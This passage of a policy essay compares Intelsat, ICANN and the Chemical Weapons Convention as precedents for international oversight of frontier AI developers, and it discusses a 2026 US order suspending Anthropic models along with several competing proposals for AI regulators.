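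Later members could take no more than 17% in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. COMSAT's quota could therefore fall from 61% to about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), which was still a majority.

COMSAT could win an ordinary vote alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the main budgets and COMSAT's own pay as manager, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5% (3.75 + 2.75 + 2), so the European members could block a proposal if they all refused to support it. But on some urgent matters the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, so COMSAT could then go ahead with just those three, and the Europeans could only delay it. In practice, according to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

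COMSAT bought the satellites from other companies by competitive tender. When bids were equally good, it was supposed to spread the work among the member countries roughly by quota. Members could use inventions from these contracts without paying royalties. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

#### The renegotiation and the Soviet rival

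The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by 1 January 1970. European governments expected their bargaining position to improve as they caught up in technology. But the temporary terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so every delay helped the United States. The conference opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late.

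| | Terms of 1964 | Terms of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never below half | At most 40%, however much the United States used the system |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |
| Body in which each state had one vote | None | Assembly of Parties |

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but quotas depended on international telephone traffic and most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so it would have been a minor shareholder in an American-run system. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allies and gave each member one vote. Intersputnik had weaker technology and few customers, so it remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AI body led by China would be a more serious competitor, because China has its own frontier developers.

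Commercial competition did more damage to Intelsat. Domestic satellite systems took some of its business in the 1970s, regional ones followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most of its voice traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge all its customers the same rates, so competition in rich countries also reduced its income from poor ones. The United States lost much of its political interest in the system when the Cold War ended. The US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (1999) cited "extraordinary technological and market changes" when it supported privatisation, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

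#### Whether Intelsat is a model for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. They argue that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the United States and its allies both gained more than they would have if the United States had acted alone. They don't argue that such a project would be desirable. If governments want one, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest starting with a few allies, temporary terms and weighted votes, so that the United States keeps most of the control and has a reason to join.

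There is a strong case for moving quickly. Intelsat's members signed their agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, whereas the IAEA opened nearly four years after Eisenhower proposed it. Temporary terms let governments postpone their hardest disputes until the system was working. The same approach would suit AI because the technology changes so quickly.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how government and industry relate. In the early 1960s only the US government could launch a Western satellite, so AT&T needed its help to build a satellite system. Forethought acknowledges that private companies own almost all the specialised processors used for AI. COMSAT also started before anyone had a commercial satellite network. An equivalent AI company would have to merge, buy or displace developers that already have products and investors.

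Sharing the technology would be harder too. The 1964 agreement gave members the inventions from satellite contracts but excluded anything to do with rockets, which could also carry nuclear weapons. The founders could therefore separate the useful part of the technology from the dangerous part. With an advanced AI model, the same weights might be used to design a medicine or plan a cyberattack. A commenter on the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access only to a small group of founders, which would reduce the risk but give other states less reason to join.

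They make a better point about bargaining power. In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build their own satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. Today American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch machines that make them, so allies could ask for more than the Europeans got, but might also hold out longer and slow the negotiations.

MacAskill later drew up a more detailed plan, which relies heavily on Intelsat, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) called the plan work in progress and said he did not intend to pursue that line of research. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance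 Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would instead leave development to corporations, encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, and have governments set the rules. His approach is more practical if AGI arrives soon, because the companies already exist. But a foreign shareholder learns little about whether a model is safe. Intelsat's members were also co-owners who wanted their satellites to make money, not independent inspectors. Intelsat is therefore a much better precedent for the pooled development that some middle powers are considering than for outside oversight.

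### ICANN: a supervisor that promised to leave

Computers find each other on the internet by number, and the domain name system translates names that people can remember into those numbers. A list called the root zone file sits at the top of the system. If an ending such as .com or .cn is missing from the list, addresses that use it do not work for most people.

The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department created, and the US government paid contractors to run much of the naming system. In 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise that system, as Information Today recounts. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, took over the work the following year. Its board makes policy with input from network operators, companies that sell names, engineers, users and governments.

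The US government kept a contract with ICANN that let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) approve changes to the root zone file. NTIA never refused a change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016). Its role reassured many internet users because the United States could step in if ICANN went bankrupt or came under the control of a single company or country.

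#### Why other governments objected

All governments could advise ICANN through a committee, but only the United States held the contract, so changes to Iran's or China's country domain needed American approval. American officials could also influence ICANN without formally refusing anything. In 2005, after American conservative groups complained about a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay it. ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011.

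Distrust grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. That October the internet's main technical organisations called for ICANN to become more global, with all governments taking part "on an equal footing". The American position was already awkward, because the United States argued at the UN against government control of the internet while keeping a special power for itself.

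#### What the delayed exit achieved

In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up its role once the internet's users and operators had agreed on a replacement. It required the plan to have broad support and to keep the system secure, stable and open. The United States would not accept another government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place, which ruled out the UN control that some of its critics wanted.

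The American contract was due to end in September 2015, but the NTIA extended it for a year because the plan was not ready. By ICANN's count, the participants spent 800 hours in meetings and exchanged more than 32,000 emails. One group arranged who would run the technical functions, and another designed checks on ICANN's board. The NTIA insisted that both matters be settled before it left.

The second group created an "Empowered Community", a legal body through which ICANN's constituent groups can reject a budget, remove the board, inspect the accounts and start a review whose result binds ICANN. The group tested its design against 37 possible crises, including insolvency and capture by one faction. Governments gained less than many had hoped. ICANN must try to find a solution when governments give formal advice, but that advice requires full consensus, so any one government can block it.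 The board can also reject the advice with 60% of its votes, and ICANN remains under Californian law.

Many members of the US Congress opposed the transfer because they feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence. Congress barred the NTIA from spending money on it in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. Opponents also went to court, but IP-Watch's *Last Formal Tie to Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (2016) reported that a federal judge in Texas refused to block the transfer. The contract expired on 1 October 2016.

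The delay gave ICANN time to replace American supervision with its own checks, and the US promise to leave gave participants a reason to finish that work. The US government also got to choose the conditions. But it had described its role as temporary from the start, and other governments had a legitimate complaint when it lasted 18 years. A home state that founds an AI body could write the conditions for its withdrawal into the charter, along with a date after which it would have to justify staying.

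Businesses that sell internet names accept ICANN's contracts because they need those names to be in the root zone file. An AI body would lack this advantage over developers, who can sell their models without appearing on any international list.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspectors in commercial plants

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. A treaty that banned only finished weapons would have been easy to evade, so negotiators in Geneva wanted inspectors to visit commercial plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, observed that arms control had seldom affected private industry directly.

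#### The Canberra conference and trial inspections

By the late 1980s, talks on a chemical weapons treaty were stuck on how to separate weapons chemicals from legitimate ones and how to check compliance, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. Chemical companies also faced a scandal because a West German firm, Imhausen, had helped Libya build a suspected weapons plant at Rabta. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP, 1991) describes the calls for export controls that followed. Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Control* records a British minister telling Parliament that nineteen Western states were already coordinating such controls in January 1989 while they waited for a treaty. Without a treaty, companies faced more of these controls and continued suspicion.

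Australia invited governments and companies to Canberra that September. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers promised to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons. They had previously disagreed about inspections, mainly because they feared for their trade secrets. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had negotiated the statement for months, and the last obstacle was developing countries' worry that a ban would hold back their economies. Libya and Syria did not attend the conference, where the newspaper counted 70 governments and Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, counted 65.

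The companies then had a direct interest in making the inspection rules workable. From the late 1980s several governments, including the American one, held trial inspections at working plants and sent the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Companies learned from these trials what inspectors would need to see, and could object to particular methods before the rules became law. Governments took another three years after the Canberra statement to finish the treaty text, but the statement made it hard for a reluctant government to claim that industry would never accept inspection.

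#### Trade secrets and national authorities

The convention came into force in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors must keep what they learn confidential, and a company can ask them to study sensitive documents on site without taking copies. They can also analyse a sample with software that reports only the chemicals the treaty lists, which keeps the other ingredients secret. At a more sensitive site, the owner may cover equipment and switch off computer screens as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

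Every member state must have a national authority, which collects reports from companies, passes them to the OPCW and accompanies the inspectors. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, anyone who refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection there commits an offence. India had received 393 industrial inspections by November 2024. The Australian authority protects confidential information during inspections, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*. Inspectors therefore rely on domestic law to get into factories, and companies deal mostly with officials they know.

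The system is weaker because some states have no such law. Of the 193 members, 164 had reported legislation by the end of 2024, and only 128 had laws that covered all the basic requirements (OPCW, 2025). The United States has laws but added exceptions in 1998. Its president can refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The United States would probably demand similar exceptions in an AI treaty.

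#### How many plants the inspectors visit

The OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in each of the two main pandemic years and recovered to 200 in 2024. How often the OPCW inspects a plant depends heavily on what the plant makes.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with few uses besides weapons | 28 | 11 | 2½ years |
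| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest commercial uses | 229 | 42 | 5½ years |
| Schedule 3: ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

These long waits make sense for plants that pose little risk, though a plant in the last group could have the equipment to make something more dangerous. OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India (2025) urged the staff to carry out all 241 and called this a return to the old level, not an increase. The 2027 figure may have changed, because CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists a new decision in October 2026 on the 2027 draft budget.

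The inspectors found nothing that raised serious doubts about compliance in 2024, but they asked for more information in 108 of the 200 cases. Trade records were less reliable. Countries declared 807 large shipments of listed ingredients between them for 2023, and the records for 567 (70%) contained a discrepancy. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical errors, but they would make a real diversion harder to notice.

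Routine visits also cover only plants that a state has declared. A member that suspects a secret plant can request a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. A similar power to request AI inspections might also go unused.

### Why the companies cooperated

Profit mattered most with satellites. COMSAT's shareholders expected a return, telephone companies gained a new way to carry calls, and manufacturers competed for contracts. An AI body that only inspects cannot offer companies these rewards, but passing its international tests could help them sell their models if hospitals, banks or government buyers preferred models that had passed. A joint development project could also offer contracts, but the leading developers already attract private capital and might not want a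 partner with voting rights.

Chemical companies probably also cooperated because they feared worse rules. They faced export controls and public anger with or without a treaty, and a treaty at least let them influence its methods. Frontier AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate where they face the EU's AI Act and different rules elsewhere. The pressure is weaker in the United States, where the federal government opposes most of this regulation. If Washington threatened a strict national inspection regime, these companies might soon support a common international one.

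The chemical treaty also made it costly for a country to stay out. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and from 2000 the ban extended to Schedule 2 ingredients. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. Because its customers' governments had already agreed to inspection, the industry lobbied the Senate to do the same. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

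The counterpart for AI is the trade in advanced chips, which Belfield's treaty plan would limit in a similar way. But American chemical companies needed foreign customers more than those customers needed American chemicals, whereas the United States controls much of the AI chip supply chain and has most of the leading developers. States that excluded it would lose access to chips and models they could not easily replace. A trade limit would work well against a smaller country that refused inspection, but would work against the United States only if a large market such as the EU's joined the group.

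Confidentiality translates better to AI. An evaluator could send test questions to a model on the developer's own computers and report only whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a pathogen. This resembles software that checks a sample only for listed chemicals. But an AI company has more to lose, because someone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, while a chemical inspector who leaks a production temperature reveals only one part of a process. The test results may also be dangerous, since a criminal could use them to choose which model to steal. An AI body would have to show that it can keep secrets before it asks a developer for deep access, and trial inspections would be a sensible way to do that.

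### Whether frontier AI developers are more powerful

The size of the companies gives little support to the idea that these methods worked only because the companies were weaker than today's AI developers. AT&T employed more than 700,000 people in the early 1960s and dominated a service on which the whole American economy depended. The US government still stopped it from owning the satellite system, and pressed it to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever both were practical. Each chemical producer was smaller relative to its government, but the producers were spread over dozens of countries and could have lobbied in each.

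The difference in knowledge is more convincing. Governments had paid for much of the early research on satellites and had created the network behind the internet. They knew even more about chemical weapons because they had made them, and eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes. An official in 1989 could judge a company's claim that an inspection method was useless or too intrusive, but most governments cannot judge such a claim about a frontier model.

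Governments also had more control over what the companies needed. They owned the rockets that launched satellites and held the contract for the internet's root zone file. Frontier AI developers need electricity, chips and permission to build data centres, which gives governments some influence, but private companies supply most of the chips and capital.

Legal power has changed less. Anthropic's compliance with the American order of June 2026 shows that a home state can still command a frontier developer when it wants to. The US government may not want to, because it sees the company as an asset in its competition with China, much as it once saw satellites in its competition with the Soviet Union. The Soviet rivalry led it to overrule AT&T in the 1960s, whereas the rivalry with China gives American officials a reason to protect their developers from foreign inspectors.

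An AI inspectorate would have only a handful of frontier developers to visit, rather than 5,072 chemical plants, so it could inspect each one closely and often. But a single developer that refused inspection might be the one with the most dangerous model, whereas the OPCW can still check thousands of other plants if one chemical company shuts its inspectors out.

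## How an international body can reach private AI companies

Treaties mostly create duties for states. An international rule binds a private AI developer only after governments agree on it, each government turns it into domestic law, and a regulator or court applies that law to the company. If the developer's home state never passes the law, the company can legally turn international inspectors away.

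Countries turn treaties into law in different ways. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, while Britain needs an Act of Parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and Congress often has to pass a separate law before courts will enforce it. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must review convictions like that of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with the court's rulings. But in 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that the ruling did not bind Texas, because Congress had never made it enforceable, and Texas executed Medellín. Without a law from Congress, an AI treaty that the United States joined might likewise not bind a developer in California.

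Domestic AI laws also have gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that companies sell only for military or national-security use, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exceptions recur across the countries it covers. A treaty that relies on such laws would probably not cover the version of a model sold to an army, even if it covered the version sold to hospitals.

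The law also needs requirements that outsiders can verify and audit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can meet this need. A rule could, for instance, require developers to isolate cybersecurity tests from the internet and keep records of them. This would cover the kind of internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But auditors depend heavily on the company's own records. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would therefore place permanent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories.

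The United States has no federal law that does this. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens. California could require a developer based there to accept outside tests, but it could not join an AI treaty because the Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government.

### Contracts and conditions of sale

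Where no law requires a developer to cooperate, an international body can sign a contract with it instead. Companies already accept outside testers voluntarily. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

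A contract for access should specify whether testers see the model with or without its safeguards, how long they have, who may publish the results, and what the developer must do if the testers find something dangerous. The body can negotiate these terms without waiting for a legislature. But a company that would lose billions from a delay may prefer to break the contract and pay damages, and an order from its home state can override the contract.

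In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for their tests, and prompt notice of serious weaknesses. An international body could ask for the same fairly complete set of terms, and Anthropic would struggle to argue that they are unworkable. However, a body that can't force companies to withdraw products should expect less, because Anthropic made these promises to a government that had just forced it to withdraw two.

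Conditions of sale, such as those in the EU's AI Act, are stronger because the buyer's country enforces them by law, but they don't apply to a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. The organization would develop minimum safety standards with those regulators. It would then assess whether each country had put the standards into law, could enforce them, and was getting results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money-laundering rules.

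Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's supervision inadequate, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country issue three kinds of licence:

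- **Models** trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would describe the training data, method and hardware in advance, and they or a third party would evaluate the risks.
- **Companies** that train large models. To get a licence, they would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They would have to account for their chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse service to unlicensed companies and projects.

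The data-centre licence would help regulators find a developer that had never applied for a licence. Trager and colleagues said governments would need to adjust the threshold for models, and only a year later Belfield gave a threshold a hundred times as high.

#### Trade as the penalty

Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. In the strongest version, a country would have to adopt these bans to be certified.

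That last condition addresses a common weakness of treaties. A government that punishes a violator loses money and goodwill, so each would prefer that another do it. Under this condition, a government that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

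Whether a country joins depends on how many of its customers have already joined. In an invented example, a country earns 100 a year from exports that rely on AI, certified countries buy 45% of those exports, and meeting the standards would cost 30 a year. Staying out would cost the country 45, so it joins. If a member that buys 20% of the exports then leaves the scheme, the country would lose only 25 by leaving too, which is less than it spends on meeting the standards. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The founding group therefore needs to be large enough to lose a big member and still be worth joining.

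The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls would have to develop. Governments could more easily start by banning the sale of uncertified models, or of access to them, and accept that some goods made with them would still be imported.

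It would be a bigger problem if the United States did not join. If it were uncertified, members would have to ban the American models that many of their own hospitals and banks use, so they would probably make an exception. A better exception would let an American company place itself under a certified country's regulator for the models it sells to members. That regulator would still not oversee the company's unreleased models at home.

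#### Who would run it

Small countries might not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier AI, so the organisation could monitor companies for them at their request. Trager and colleagues would give seats on its board to governments with and without frontier companies, and to technical experts and civil society. Some seats could go to whichever states had the most advanced AI industries at the time, as on the IAEA's board.

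They admit that control of the organisation would cause conflict. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but the leading AI powers share fewer interests, and some might use the organisation to learn a rival's secrets. That is partly why they would leave the companies to national regulators.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit. Three years after the Bletchley summit, nobody has founded the organisation. Its design is still the most complete proposal for how a treaty could reach companies, but it depends on the leading AI states already regulating their developers, and the United States has not passed the necessary law.

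### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. Six weeks later, the US government forced the company to withdraw that model's successor.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations received Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any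 foreigner, including its own foreign employees.

The government never published the order or named its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but never to cut off every foreigner.

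Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. It said the jailbreak had exposed only routine skills, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's findings. Anthropic was defending its own product, so an independent test would be better evidence, but the government published none. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

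The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the former White House staffer Dean Ball, argues that the United States had in effect created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew.

#### Dependence abroad

Foreign customers lost both models for reasons their governments could not examine. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after a government approval on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* lists a 1 July article about unpredictable American export controls testing technology cooperation with India.

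Most countries have few alternatives. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that rent out computing power, in only 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions with the processors that AI needs, and the United States and China together had almost as many such regions (49) as the rest of the world (52). Gomes expects some users to move to providers outside Western regulation when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. An American security order could therefore increase the use of Chinese models, which American officials know less about.

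A home state that wants others to trust a body it leads could accept limits on such orders. It could promise to notify its partners of any order and explain why it was issued, and to let the body's foreign testers keep their access while the order is in force. Without guaranteed access for those testers, the home state could end an international inspection just by issuing an order.

### The plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

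By mid-July, the heads of three leading AI developers had each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans, which all cite dangerous cyber and biological capabilities as an urgent threat and would regulate only the most powerful models. The plans differ on whether the government should have the final say.

**Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, called on 14 July for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposed body would create tests for dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Review could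 later become a condition for entering the market. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out the main source of its power, a federal law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. A broker who leaves must give up that business. Hassabis's body would begin without such a law. A review shortly before release would also come too late for dangers that arise while a company trains or tests a model.

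Hassabis wanted his proposed AI standards body to open before the end of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) noted that he had discussed it with the White House, European officials and competing developers. But the American framework published in November still describes an industry that oversees itself, with "no referee". The body had probably not begun reviewing models by then, a few weeks before his target date.

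Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries. His proposal resembles the scheme of Trager and colleagues and likewise depends on national law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) had already called for a federal system, so the two proposals could fit together. However, China would be unlikely to join a forum led by the US, and its absence would leave out the other main home state of AI companies.

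Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block the release of a model. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic also said that government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This plan would do the most to supply the missing domestic law, because the agency could give orders to American companies. People in other countries would benefit whenever the agency stopped a dangerous model, but they would have no say in its decisions.

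The White House chose something weaker, a voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed there on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, calls such self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". That is slightly unfair, because an outside auditor may discover things that a company would rather not know. But no law obliges the company to act on the auditor's findings, and acting could be very expensive. The same article reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. A company with roughly $414 billion of fixed commitments would find it hard to pause for long just because it had promised to.

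| Plan | Who decides | Power over a developer at the start | How it could reach other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | None; review is voluntary | Other governments could adopt its tests |
| Altman | US-led forum of states | None directly; it certifies countries | Members would apply its standards through their own laws |
| Amodei | US federal agency | Can block a release | Only through its hold on American developers |
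| White House accord | The companies, with outside auditors | None | Foreign developers could make the same promises |

### Whether a national body can become an international one

A national regulator can have worldwide influence if other countries accept its decisions. For decades, aviation authorities abroad largely relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day, both before the United States. European officials then did their own review before letting it fly again.

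An American AI body could gain and lose influence in the same way. Other governments would use its results while they trusted it, and would need their own experts to notice when to stop. That trust might be hard to win now. Ball writes that the administration dismissed a new head of its AI testing centre within days of the appointment, and that the centre's staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of this year's crisis over Mythos.

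Rasser suggests a more equal arrangement. Congress would create an AI security agency with clear legal powers, and the United States and its allies would work towards accepting each other's reviews. A British or Japanese agency could then question a weak American review. This would suit countries that already have good testers but do little for Kenya or Barbados, which would have to accept other countries' decisions.

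To become international, an American body would also need foreign governments on its board, money from several countries and a legal guarantee that the US government could not withhold its findings. These are easier to include at the start than to add later. ICANN remained under American supervision for 18 years, even though its functions mattered much less to national security than AI oversight does.

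### Objections to regulating companies through an international body

#### Capture

The developers know more about frontier AI than any regulator, employ most of the experts and, under Hassabis's plan, would pay most of the bills. They could therefore come to control the body that oversees them. A minority of the industry can be enough. In 1980 an American standards association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

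Rasser replies that having no institution also leads to capture, citing a case in June when one company's unverified claims got another's products shut down. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that an industry-funded body would be better. Rasser himself wants a public agency with safeguards against capture.

Trager and colleagues, who included two Microsoft employees, point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies cannot outvote everyone else by recruiting members. An AI body could copy this structure. It should also have its own testers, because a balanced board can still make bad decisions if all its information comes from the companies.

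#### Antitrust law

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. If several developers delayed their models because a private body had advised it, a customer or smaller rival could accuse them of acting as a cartel. The steel companies' vote led to such a lawsuit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the vote.

Close public supervision offers companies some protection from antitrust law. In 2007 the Supreme Court dismissed an antitrust case against banks over how they sold new shares, largely because the SEC already regulated that conduct. Hassabis's body might gain similar protection once federal law governed it, but it would be more exposed while it was still voluntary. Congress could exempt the sharing of safety information and delays that a public agency approves. An international body would need similar exemptions from the EU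 and other large markets, which have their own competition laws. The antitrust objection is therefore a reason to let public officials decide whether to delay a model, as Amodei proposes.

#### Chinese developers

No American regulator can inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and American developers complain that strict rules at home would help their Chinese competitors. They do face real competition. Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* in July that the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot had shocked the world.

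Certification would suit China better than foreign inspection, because Chinese officials would deal with Chinese companies. China would still have to let outsiders judge how well its regulator worked. If it refused, other countries could test Chinese models before allowing their sale. "Chips for Peace", a proposal published by Lawfare, calls for the United States and its democratic allies to regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries and coordinate their policies. The allies could use their hold on the chip supply chain to encourage others to accept the rules. Doing so might slow Chinese developers, but it would also confirm China's suspicion that the rules exist to keep it behind.

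A body without China could still reduce the danger from the companies it covers, but it should not claim to have made frontier AI safe worldwide. Its member countries should expect their AI developers to demand looser rules each time a Chinese model catches up.

#### Open-weight models

No regulator can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Bans are hard to enforce even inside companies. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

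A body can best reduce this risk before a model is published, while one company still holds the weights. A national licence could require tests of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. For models already in circulation, governments can regulate the platforms that host them, the data centres that run them at scale and the businesses that sell services based on them. None of this would stop a careful criminal with a private computer. The licence would also fail if the developer's home state did not require one, and Kahn reported that Xi Jinping has signalled continued support for open models. For these models, time spent repairing software and protecting laboratories may do more good than another inspection rule.

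### How private control changes the choice for governments

A government that wants to found an international body should estimate the chance of each legal step as well as the chance of a signature. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's home state has a 50% chance of signing the charter. If it does, its legislature has a 40% chance of passing the necessary law, and the company then has a 90% chance of complying. The body would have an 18% chance of reaching the company (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9). If the home state already had the law, the chance would be 45% (0.5 × 0.9).

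For a home state, the most useful first step is therefore to regulate its own developers. The United States could create a regulator with published standards, the power to block a release and a duty to admit outside testers. It would then have something to offer when it asked China to do the same. It would also need an international body less, because it could control its own developers without one. Its remaining reasons to found one would be to check foreign developers and reassure foreign customers, and both require sharing control.

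The EU can found a body around common conditions of sale without waiting for the United States. Most other countries would do better to support such a body by adopting the same conditions and lending it testers. In the meantime, they can also sign access contracts with companies, as long as they don't treat a company's consent as a legal right to access.

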